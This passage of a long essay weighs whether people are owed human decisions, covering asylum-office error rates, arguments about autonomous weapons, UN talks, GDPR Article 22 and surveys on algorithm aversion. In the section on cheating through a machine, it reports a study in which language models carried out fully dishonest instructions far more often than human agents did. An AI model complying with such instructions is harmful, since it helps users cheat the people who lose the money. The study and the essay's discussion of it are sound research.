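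|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Model decides | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| Model for the majority, officials for the minority | 75 | 20 | 95 |

The total is the same as before, but now the office knows in advance who will be worse off. Speakers of the minority language suffer 25 more errors so that everyone else can suffer 105 fewer. This is much closer to the dam that floods the farmers' land, and Wiggins's limit is relevant here. An office that knows these figures and uses the model for everybody is treating one group's losses as acceptable for the sake of a lower total.

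Huq agrees that it is a serious concern when errors fall more heavily on people who are already disadvantaged. But he treats this as a question of equality, separate from any right to a human decision, because human deciders can distribute their errors just as badly and make more of them. He also points to mathematical results showing that a system usually cannot treat groups equally by every measure of fairness. For example, a model might assess two groups of 100 applicants, with 80 people in danger in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, it wrongly refuses 10% of those in danger and wrongly accepts 10% of those who are safe. But 8 of its 26 refusals in the first group are wrong (31%), compared with 2 of its 74 refusals in the second (about 3%).

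This conflict remains whoever decides, but that does not excuse an error rate of 45% for one group when officials could bring it down to 20%. The office could bring the officials back for only the minority's claims. There would then be 95 errors in all, fewer than if either the officials or the model decided every claim. Those 100 people would get a human decider because the officials judge their claims more accurately, and that reason would no longer apply once the engineers had corrected the model.

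## Machines that decide to kill

Opponents of autonomous weapons have pressed the argument from dignity harder than most people who write about judges or welfare offices, because nobody can undo a killing, whereas an official can reopen an asylum claim. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, described these weapons in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* as able, once activated, to select and attack targets without further human intervention. People still build, buy and launch the weapon, but nobody chooses the particular person it kills.

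Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, adds that the weapon must be complex enough to leave some doubt about whom it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. This condition is meant to exclude simpler automatic systems, such as the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range. Armed forces want such weapons, he explains, because remotely piloted drones depend on satellite links that an enemy can jam or destroy, air combat may leave only seconds to react, and drone crews are expensive and often bored. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a large scale.

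In a hypothetical case, a nineteen-year-old conscript is carrying mortar shells along a track at night. A drone that has circled the area for six hours classifies him as an enemy combatant and kills him. The classification is correct, as is the model's refusal of the asylum applicant, and the laws of war would have allowed a human pilot to kill him too.

### Heyns on the worth of a life

Heyns argued that taking any human life calls for at least some deliberation. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he told the UN Human Rights Council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He argued that this deliberation requires some grasp of what a life is worth, which machines cannot have because they "lack morality and mortality", a phrase quoted in JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). He concluded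 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, and asked for a moratorium. The argument extends to combatants, since Heyns held that human rights law protects their dignity as well, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

The first premise doesn't settle what the deliberation has to be about. A commander and her lawyers may have spent weeks deciding that the drone could attack men who carry ammunition on this track, knowing that young men would die. But they never considered this conscript, because they had never heard of him. So Heyns's argument requires someone to deliberate about the individual. Soldiers often can't do that either. A man who fires at a muzzle flash has half a second to think, and Heyns asked for deliberation only where it is feasible.

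It is also unclear why a decider should have to be mortal. One possible answer is that soldiers are permitted to kill each other partly because each risks being killed, which makes the fight fair. The drone risks nothing, but neither does a pilot who controls one from another continent. A better answer is that someone who will die herself knows what she is taking from another person. This resembles Wiggins's idea that a shared nature helps people understand one another, and it makes mortality a source of insight that a machine might or might not gain in another way.

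### Asaro on lawful killing

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, makes a legal argument in his 2012 article "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems". He starts from the human right not to be killed arbitrarily, and considers a killing arbitrary unless a human being has judged it justified in that particular case. He argues that a program can detect that a target fits a rule, but cannot judge whether the rule suits the situation or take responsibility for applying it. A weapon that kills without human judgment therefore kills arbitrarily, in his view, even if military lawyers would have approved the target.

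Asaro compares this with due process. A state may not imprison a guilty man without a trial, even if a trial would certainly have convicted him. The comparison is less convincing on a battlefield, where soldiers may attack the conscript simply because he is an enemy combatant, even while he sleeps. An artillery officer must judge whether a building is a barracks, but she doesn't judge each man inside. If her judgment about the barracks is enough to make their deaths lawful, it is hard to see why the commander's judgment about the track isn't enough to make the conscript's death lawful.

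Asaro has a stronger case where the law provides no formula, as with the rule that an attack must not kill civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. According to Sparrow, whether an attack is proportionate depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether there is another way to achieve it, and whether the chance will come again. In 2016 Sparrow could hardly imagine a computer making such judgments without human-level intelligence. Machines have improved a great deal since then, so an objection of principle should not depend on their being unable to make them.

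Asaro's principle applies however well a machine would choose, because he wants a person to take responsibility for each killing. That brings him close to Tasioulas on answerability. But a judge can explain her decision to the man she sentences, while nobody can explain anything to a conscript killed by an autonomous drone. The commander who launched the drone could answer to the conscript's mother or to a court martial, but could explain only why she launched it, not why it attacked him.

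### Sparrow on respect for enemies

Sparrow builds on Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972). Nagel held that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him "as a subject". We must respond to him and not merely to the circumstances, in a way that he could recognise. A soldier who stops to ask whether a man is a civilian is asking whether he has a right not to be attacked, and Sparrow thinks the soldier acknowledges the man's humanity by asking this.

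If enemies are owed a relation of this kind, it has to hold between persons. Sparrow writes that when an autonomous weapon attacks, there is in some fundamental sense no one who decides whether the target should live or die. The attack therefore lacks both the relation and the respect that goes with it.

Sparrow himself raises the main difficulty with this argument, which is that it treats the robot as the killer when we could equally regard it as the means by which an officer kills. The relation would then hold between the officer and the conscript. The officer doesn't know who the conscript is, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. But Sparrow notes that the more advocates of these weapons praise a robot's ability to make complex decisions by itself, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out the officer's intention.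 He accepts, though, that some weapons now in development will have no agency at all.

Sparrow therefore falls back on the argument that killing people in this way expresses contempt for them. He compares it to mutilating a dead enemy, which is a war crime even though the dead feel nothing and societies differ about what counts as mutilation. Mutilation is wrong because it shows contempt for the dead person. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill human beings treats them like vermin, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to doing so. He admits that his case is much weaker than critics of the weapons might like because it relies on convention, but he still thinks it can support a treaty that bans the weapons as "evil in themselves".

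Conventions about weapons change. In 1139 a church council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, but armies later used them freely. Poison gas became less acceptable over time, and Sparrow hopes that autonomous weapons will too. A treaty banning them would then help make their use wrong, because using a banned weapon shows contempt more clearly than using a permitted one. Many insults depend on custom in this way. But if the insult depends only on custom, people who grow up with these weapons may see nothing insulting in them.

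### Shells, mines and bombs

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that autonomous weapons threaten dignity in any way that older weapons don't. In a 2016 essay he argued that, for the people under attack, a bomb is just as terrible whether a pilot or a program released it. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey found the same weakness in the dignity arguments when she reviewed them in 2019, and she advised opponents of the weapons not to rely on dignity alone. In a reply to Sparrow, also titled *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) call the contrast between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Shells and landmines also kill people without recognising them.

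Someone who believes in the dignity argument could accept the comparison and condemn the older weapons as well, but hardly any government would consider giving up artillery. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because mines go on maiming civilians for decades after a war. Five of Russia's neighbours have left the treaty banning them since 2025 because they want mines for their own defence.

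A more promising reply is that a shell doesn't select anyone. The gunner makes every decision, and chance determines whom it hits. The drone may ignore a shepherd on the track and kill the conscript ten minutes later, so it treats the two differently on grounds that no person has applied to either of them. This difference is real, but not obviously for the worse. Suppose engineers fit a landmine with a sensor that stops it exploding under a child. The mine now selects its victims, which it didn't do before, yet few people would say that adding the sensor wrongs the soldiers who still set it off. If the engineers improve the sensor until the mine explodes only under enemy soldiers, they will have built something very like a stationary version of the drone.

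### What the dead man has lost

The conscript dies whether a person or a machine chose him, and he never learns how it happened. He may still have lost something, because we can wrong people who never find out, as when someone secretly reads her brother's diary. But a human decision could be worth less to him than to a litigant, who can read the judge's reasons, argue with them and appeal. If a human decision has process value for the conscript, it can only be that somebody considered him for a moment before he died.

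Surrender is different because a human decision might leave him alive. He could drop the shells and raise his hands. Sparrow thinks a weapon might learn to recognise a white flag, or armies might agree to carry electronic "surrender beacons". He is more worried about people who can't signal. An unconscious soldier may look to a machine much like one lying in ambush, and a warship that needs its whole crew to stay afloat may have the same radar profile as one ready to fight. The law protects people who are out of action in this way. These are good reasons to keep a person watching for as long as people are better than machines at seeing that someone is no longer a threat.

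### Fewer civilian deaths

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually behave better in war than soldiers do. According to Sparrow, Arkin expects them to have better sensors and to be free of fear and anger. They could also take greater risks to confirm a target before they fire. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a family's car because waiting could get him killed. In that situation his mortality is a handicap, although Heyns regarded mortality as a qualification for deciding about life and death.

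Suppose that soldiers kill three civilians for every ten combatants, and that autonomous weapons would kill two. In a campaign that kills 1,000 combatants, soldiers would kill 300 civilians and autonomous weapons would kill 200. If humans kept the decision to kill, 100 more civilians would die.

Sparrow uses the same ratios to argue that this is the wrong comparison. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians can't excuse himself by pointing out that others typically kill three. Sparrow suggests that the standard should be perfection, since no soldier ever has to target civilians, and that only someone who counts nothing but casualties would be satisfied with a better average. He is right about the soldier's excuse, but a general is choosing which force to send rather than excusing a killing. If he knows that soldiers and machines will both kill civilians by mistake, he can't send either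 under a standard of perfection, and sometimes he has to send one.

Civilians might prefer the machines. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. He replies that such consent is practically coerced, because the alternative is a threat from the other force. Their preference doesn't make the attack legitimate, but it is good evidence of which attack they would rather face, and that matters once an attack of some kind is going to happen. Jenkins and Purves conclude that if sending soldiers would be permissible, sending autonomous weapons that would kill fewer civilians is compatible with respect. Even if the conscript has a complaint, it is hard to believe that it outweighs the lives of the people in the next village.

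The number of lives at stake depends on where armies use the weapons. In 2016 Sparrow thought they might become reliable against submarines, aircraft and tanks, which are easy to tell from civilian objects, but not in a crowded city for the foreseeable future. If he was right, they would work best where there are few civilians to save. Limiting their targets to tanks and ships would not satisfy the dignity argument either, because there are people inside.

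### Whether soldiers see the people they kill

The argument from dignity assumes that a human soldier would give the conscript something that the drone does not. If that is recognition, Weil is hard to cite in its support, because she thought that war suspends recognition.

George Orwell was lying in wait for the enemy during the Spanish Civil War when a man jumped out of a trench and ran along the parapet, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that a man in that position is "visibly a fellow-creature". An artillery crew twenty kilometres away would not have noticed. A drone pilot who has watched a man eat and play with his children for three days may see more of him than a rifleman does. Whether soldiers recognise an enemy as a fellow human seems to depend on what they can see and for how long, and many human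 ways of killing allow no more recognition than an autonomous drone does.

The ability to recognize others as fellow humans doesn't reliably restrain people. In March 1968 American soldiers murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, many of them at close range. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw the same kind of people as the soldiers did, but he landed between some of the soldiers and a group of villagers and had the group flown to safety. Human soldiers may or may not recognize their victims as fellow humans, but Thompson's actions show that this recognition can save lives. If machines had been ordered to kill everyone in the village, none would have intervened as he did unless their designers had planned for it. However, the machines also would not have been angry about dead comrades, as human soldiers can be.

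A government that wants a massacre now needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. This may be a reason to keep people in armies, even if most of them see very little of those they kill. But the argument is about preventing atrocities, and it doesn't explain what is wrong with a machine killing a conscript whom a decent soldier would also have killed.

### What governments have agreed

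The UN General Assembly has voted by large majorities for non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its disarmament committee approved the first in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations. India and Russia voted against it, and China and Israel abstained. The committee vote in 2024 was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no in the full Assembly that year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The 2025 committee vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The same campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 states in favour in 2026.

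Countries discussed binding rules in separate talks in Geneva, under a convention on conventional weapons that has 128 member states. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In September 2026 the members agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, although campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of the year. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting them at the convention's review conference in November.

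They did not succeed. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the last night of the talks. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. An expert group will now draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the members will then decide whether it should be binding.

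*UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Israel also opposed a binding agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the conference's outcome and repeated its call for binding rules.

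The disagreement in Geneva was mostly about whether existing law is adequate and who should be bound by new rules. The main official reasons for keeping people involved concern responsibility and legality. A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution stresses that people have an important part to play when states use force, because this keeps somebody responsible and accountable and helps states obey international law. The committee that adopted that year's text also listed concerns about an arms race, escalation, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. None of these concerns would be a reason to object to the conscript's death if the drone were reliable and its commander accountable.

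Moral language is more common among those asking states for rules. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Since 2021 the Red Cross has recommended ruling out autonomous weapons that target people, partly on ethical grounds. Diplomats have a practical reason to prefer accountability, since governments that disagree about what dignity requires can still agree that somebody should be responsible when a weapon hits a hospital. But accountability may support only better supervision, while the argument from dignity, if it works, supports a ban on machines that choose people to kill.

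### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and The Next Web reported in October that the company had asked the full court to rehear the case. A court in California had meanwhile found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

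Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement in February 2026 that the most advanced models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons needed proper oversight, which did not yet exist. But he accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

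## What people say when a machine decides about them

Some arguments for having humans decide depend on whether people feel disrespected when a machine decides about them. Rosen's account of dignity treats disrespect as a wrong in itself, and Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons relies on a widely shared sense that such weapons express contempt. The best-known experiments on this question were done before ChatGPT, and their participants had to imagine machines unlike any they had used.

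### Whether a machine may decide

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of decisions that affect people's lives. In most of them, each participant read a short story in which either a person or a computer made a decision, then rated how acceptable it was for that person or computer to make it. In one study, 241 people read about parole decisions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.42 for a human committee and 1.80 for a supercomputer. The difference is 1.61 standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual answers vary. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large.

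Participants might have assumed that the computer would decide badly, so other studies included the outcome of the decision. In one story, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. When the child died, participants rated the doctor's role in the decision at 2.81 and the computer's at 1.91. In a separate study the operation succeeded, and participants still rated the doctor's role higher, at 3.43 compared with 2.71. The gap was a little smaller (0.62 standard deviations, down from 0.79).

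One good result doesn't show that the doctor or computer behind it is reliable, so Bigman and Gray gave another 201 people the success rates of both and asked them to choose between them. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% did.

This is how people would choose if they saw a pro tanto reason for a human decider. But the first result is weak evidence of how strong that reason is, because even a faint preference for the doctor would decide the choice when both options perform equally well. The second result is more informative, since 28% stayed with a doctor who failed five times as often. An experimenter could test smaller advantages for the machine to find the point at which most people switch. In the original asylum example, the officials get 12% of claims wrong and the model 7%, and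 these results don't show which most people would pick.

Accuracy mattered much less when people had nothing to compare. Another 482 participants each rated either the computer or the doctor, and a success rate of 95% rather than 75% made no measurable difference to their ratings of either one. Perhaps they were judging whose job it was to decide, regardless of the results.

Participants also rated how well each decider could think and feel. They thought the computers could think a little and feel almost nothing, and these ratings statistically explained much of the aversion. But giving the computer an expressive voice and having it describe its own emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suspect that people found this unnerving.

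### Feeling like an object

All these participants were judging what happened to somebody else. In *Medical AI and human dignity* (2022), Formosa, Rogers and colleagues asked 478 North Americans to imagine themselves as patients. Each read two or three short stories in which a healthcare professional or an AI app either made a diagnosis or decided who would get a kidney or a ventilator. Participants answered one set of questions about whether the decider had treated them with dignity and respect, and another about whether it had treated them as an object.

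Some of the same researchers had used these two scales in an earlier study of personnel decisions, such as hiring, promotion and firing. In it, 446 people imagined that a manager or an algorithm had decided about them. The table gives the average scores from both studies, from 1 to 5. An asterisk marks pairs where the difference could easily be due to chance.

| | Dignity and respect: human | Dignity and respect: AI | Felt like an object: human | Felt like an object: AI |
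|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a diagnosis | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| Received no diagnosis | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Got the kidney or ventilator | 3.55* | 3.37* | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Did not get it | 3.06* | 2.80* | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Good news at work | 3.88 | 3.29 | 2.53 | 3.42 |
| Bad news at work | 3.06* | 2.92* | 3.05 | 3.62 |

People felt more like objects when the AI decided than when a professional did, whatever the outcome. The differences ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations. Even participants denied a kidney or ventilator by a professional felt less like objects than those given one by the AI.

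The scores for dignity and respect are less clear. The two rows closest to the asylum applicant's situation are those in which someone is refused a scarce treatment or gets bad news at work. In both, people felt only slightly more respected by the human, and the difference may be due to chance. The human's advantage at work came mostly from good news, which people much preferred to hear from a manager.

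It's also unclear what people meant when they agreed that the AI treated them as an object. They may have been complaining, or they may have meant that an app cannot treat anyone as anything else. One participant wrote that "AI has no feelings so there is no dignity or respect involved". Another complained of being "treated as a number in an equation", but in that story a human made the decision.

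### Hearings and explanations from a robot judge

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether better procedures could make up for the lack of a human judge. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man named John Smith. In one version an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a camera, in another a court denies him bail, and in the third he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The story also varied in whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow or too complex to describe simply. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

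People rated the algorithm 0.47 lower than the human for fairness. When Chen and colleagues repeated the bail story with 5,086 people in March 2021, the gap was 0.58. A hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 and understandable reasoning raised it by 0.30, with no detectable difference in these effects between human and machine judges. Together, the two gains are about as large as the gap, so people should find a machine judge with a hearing and understandable reasoning about as fair as a human judge with neither.

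Hearings and explanations don't close the gap in perceived fairness between a model and a human judge who offers the same procedure, because they make the judge seem fairer by just as much. But courts and asylum offices often can't give everyone a long hearing. If the choice is between an unhurried hearing before a model and a decision by an official who only reads the file, these results suggest that applicants might find the two equally fair.

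The understandable judge in the story, human or machine, followed a flowchart, checking at each stage whether John met a criterion. This is close to the clerk's checklist, yet participants thought it fairer than rigorous reasoning that nobody could describe. They may care more about being able to see how a decision was made than about avoiding a mechanical procedure.

Chen and colleagues also examined why people rated the algorithm lower. Participants thought the algorithm was less accurate, even though they had been told that both deciders were very accurate. This belief accounted for an estimated 29% of the gap in ratings. Doubts about whether the algorithm had considered all the facts accounted for 27%, and doubts about whether it understood John's perspective for 12%. The feeling that John could not make his own case accounted for only 2%.

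These percentages depend on the strong assumption that nothing else influenced both people's beliefs about the algorithm and their ratings of its fairness. Someone who disliked the idea of a robot judge might have rated it lower on both accuracy and fairness. In that case, the dislike would have caused the doubts about accuracy, rather than the reverse.

If dignity explained the gap, we would expect people to object more to a machine sending a man to prison than to one refusing him a $2,500 refund for a camera. The estimated gap was 0.35 for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. These estimates are in the expected order, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out a substantial difference.

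### Language models and unfair offers

People in the role of job applicants reacted much as the patients and defendants did. In four online studies, *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* found that they thought hiring by an algorithm was less fair than hiring by a person, whether or not that person had an algorithm's help. None of these experiments involved the language models people now talk to.

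*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 participants in all. The first used the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. Participants judged how socially appropriate each of eleven possible splits would be if the first player chose it, or if a language model chose it on that player's behalf. They judged eight of the eleven less appropriate when the model chose them, including every split that gave the first player more than the other.

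The second experiment used the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. After comparing the two experiments, the researchers concluded that people object to unfair offers from a model when it alone decides and the recipient cannot respond. This fits the idea, found in both Kant and Wiggins, that it matters whether a person can refuse. The asylum applicant can't refuse the decision, so her position is closer to that of the recipient in the Dictator Game, but an appeal with a real chance of success would bring it closer to the Ultimatum Game.

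The study measured what people think a model ought to do, not how they feel when it treats them badly. In earlier research that it discusses, however, people reacted worse to low offers from humans than to low offers from computers. The researchers suggest that differences in method explain the conflict, but the two findings may be compatible. People can hold a machine to a stricter standard and still feel less insulted when it falls short because, as Sparks and Jayaram argued, it makes no sense to resent a machine.

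### Cheating through a machine

Delegation may also change the people who delegate. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

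About 95% of those who reported their own die rolls were honest. When participants could instead give the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five were honest. Cheating also rose when they could choose examples for the machine to learn from. Both methods let people get a dishonest report without asking for one. The effect appeared whether people chose to delegate or had to, according to *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper.

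These experiments do not test Wiggins's account of recognition, which concerns people who meet. His account would lead us to expect weaker inhibitions where nobody faces the person affected. But none of the participants met the researchers, who supplied the money, and most of those who reported their own rolls were still honest. The difference between conditions was how openly participants had to ask for a lie. The results therefore suggest that people cheat more when they can avoid admitting it to themselves.

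Researchers could test this expectation by letting some participants meet the person who will lose the money, keeping the others apart from that person, and having half of each group delegate. If Wiggins is right, participants who meet the victim should cheat less. If delegation does harm by keeping people apart, delegating should make little difference to how much those participants cheat.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for either a language model or another person. People did not always ask a model to cheat more often than they asked a person, but the models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions for the particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

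This finding supports the practical argument for keeping people in institutions that might receive wicked orders, since some people may refuse them. But it too fails to show that recognition played a part, because the human agents were no closer to the victim than the models were.

### A bias or a value

Many psychologists regard the reluctance to use machines as a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts often chose a human forecaster instead, even after seeing the algorithm do better. This is clearly a bad choice, since forecasts are meant to be accurate. People also lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

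In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) use "algorithm aversion" to describe people's preference for human deciders even though algorithms generally perform better. The causes they list include a belief that human experts have special knowledge, a desire for agency, and a negative moral or emotional reaction to being judged by an algorithm. Only the first of these is a belief that better information could correct. People who want to run their own lives, or who think it wrong for a machine to judge them, may know how accurate the machine is and still object.

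Tasioulas can accept that some of the reluctance is a mistake and still say that the rest is a response to a real loss. If a human judge offers answerability and reciprocity, people who hesitate to replace her with a machine may have noticed what they would lose, even if they can't put it into words.

Mistaken beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain why people are reluctant to let machines decide about them. In Bigman and Gray's experiment, 93% chose the doctor even when the machine had the same success rate. In the bail study, beliefs about accuracy explained less than a third of the gap. *In praise of computation* reports that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across various settings, and that many moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it, while many others did not. The remaining reluctance could still be a prejudice.

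If people become less reluctant to let machines decide as they grow familiar with them, that alone does not show that the reluctance was a bias. There is some evidence that people are more willing to let a computer make a moral decision if they have already come across computers doing that kind of task. Suppose the reluctance faded among people who use language models every day. Sunstein could say that they had got over a bias. Tasioulas could reply that people also get used to losing things they had good reason to value, as patients get used to seeing a different doctor at every visit. The reasons for the change would favour Sunstein if daily users had learned that the models were accurate and, when asked, could think of nothing they missed, but Tasioulas if they said they had given up expecting anybody to listen.

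A better test would vary only the things that Tasioulas says are missing. Suppose the same model decides every applicant's case, and all applicants know how accurate it is. Half of them also meet an official who has studied their case and can overturn the decision, and who explains it and takes responsibility for it. If these applicants feel much better treated, even when the official changes nothing, accuracy cannot be the reason. If meeting a friendly receptionist who knows nothing about the case has the same effect, then people mainly want company or kindness, not answerability.

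Tasioulas's view would also gain support if people objected more to machines that sentence offenders than to machines that settle small refunds, since less answerability is at stake in a refund. The robot judge experiment suggests this but doesn't establish it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were averse to algorithms even in forecasting, which does not yet decide anything about anyone. So at least some of the reluctance seems unrelated to respect.

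### Whether feeling insulted shows a wrong

Suppose a man in 1970 feels insulted that a woman is judging his case, even though he knows her record is as good as her male colleagues'. By the tests above, his feeling isn't a mistake about accuracy, and it might not fade with experience. Yet she does him no wrong, so a lasting feeling of disrespect is not enough to show that someone has a valid complaint.

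The difference between this man and the asylum applicant must lie in what each can say about the decider. The applicant can say that the model cannot take responsibility for refusing her, whereas he cannot name anything a judge owes him that a woman is unable to provide. We then have to consider whether the applicant is owed a decider who can take responsibility. Surveys can show that many people share her feeling, which is a reason to take the complaint seriously, but they can't establish that it is justified. People who don't have the feeling may still have been wronged, since they may never find out.

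People's feelings matter more when an insult depends on convention, as Sparrow thinks it does with autonomous weapons. Spitting at someone's feet is insulting largely because people take it that way. If most applicants in a country regard a decision by machine as contemptuous, and the office knows this, choosing the machine may express contempt there even if it would not elsewhere. But the loss of answerability that Tasioulas describes would remain even if customs changed and nobody minded it any more.

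There are also practical reasons to care how people feel. Chen and colleagues point to research showing that people are more willing to accept a decision if they think the procedure was fair, so an office that applicants distrust may face more appeals and less cooperation. Distress is also bad for the person who feels it, even if it is unjustified. If the people running the office could easily spare applicants some of it, for example by having an official deliver the decision, and didn't bother, they would be guilty of what Nussbaum calls denial of subjectivity, whether or not the model can feel anything.

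## What counts as leaving a decision to a human

Lawmakers who want people to make certain decisions have to define when a person has made one. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the European rule on solely automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. The EU extended the idea beyond courts in 1995, and since 2018 the rule has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

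### Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A legal effect changes someone's rights, as when an authority refuses a benefit. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: software that refuses an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

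An organisation may still leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests. The consent exception fits Kleingeld's account of using people, but an asylum applicant who can choose between a decision by the model today and one by an official in three years is hardly free to refuse.

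The invented asylum office would probably rely on the third exception. Parliament could authorise the model, but the law would have to let applicants demand human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. Since asylum files record people's politics and religion, the office would also need to show a substantial public interest. The applicant could demand that an official intervene after the model had refused her, but she could not stop the model from deciding first.

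The word "solely" in Article 22 is the hardest to interpret. According to Rijo, guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require meaningful human involvement, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if an official rubber-stamps every result. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaking these rules. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority found that the software also permanently removed some drivers for persistently low ratings. Uber has appealed and denies that it ever automated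 permanent removals, according to a report carried by Euronext. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have reviewed such decisions before they took effect, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The timing matters because a driver who gets his account back after two weeks has still lost two weeks' income.

### When a score is already a decision

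A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA scores people by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. When OQ asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

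The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that a score is itself a decision if it plays a determining role in what the lender does. On a narrower reading, OQ could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one if it had not decided anything, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

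As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depends on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". An asylum office therefore could not be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having officials sign the model's decisions if the officials nearly always followed the model.

How often an official agrees with a model is a poor measure of whether the official has thought about each case. The asylum model is wrong about 7% of claims. An official who studied every file and caught every error would agree with it 93% of the time, and one who signed without reading would agree 100% of the time. A court that looked only at agreement rates might conclude that neither official had thought about the claims.

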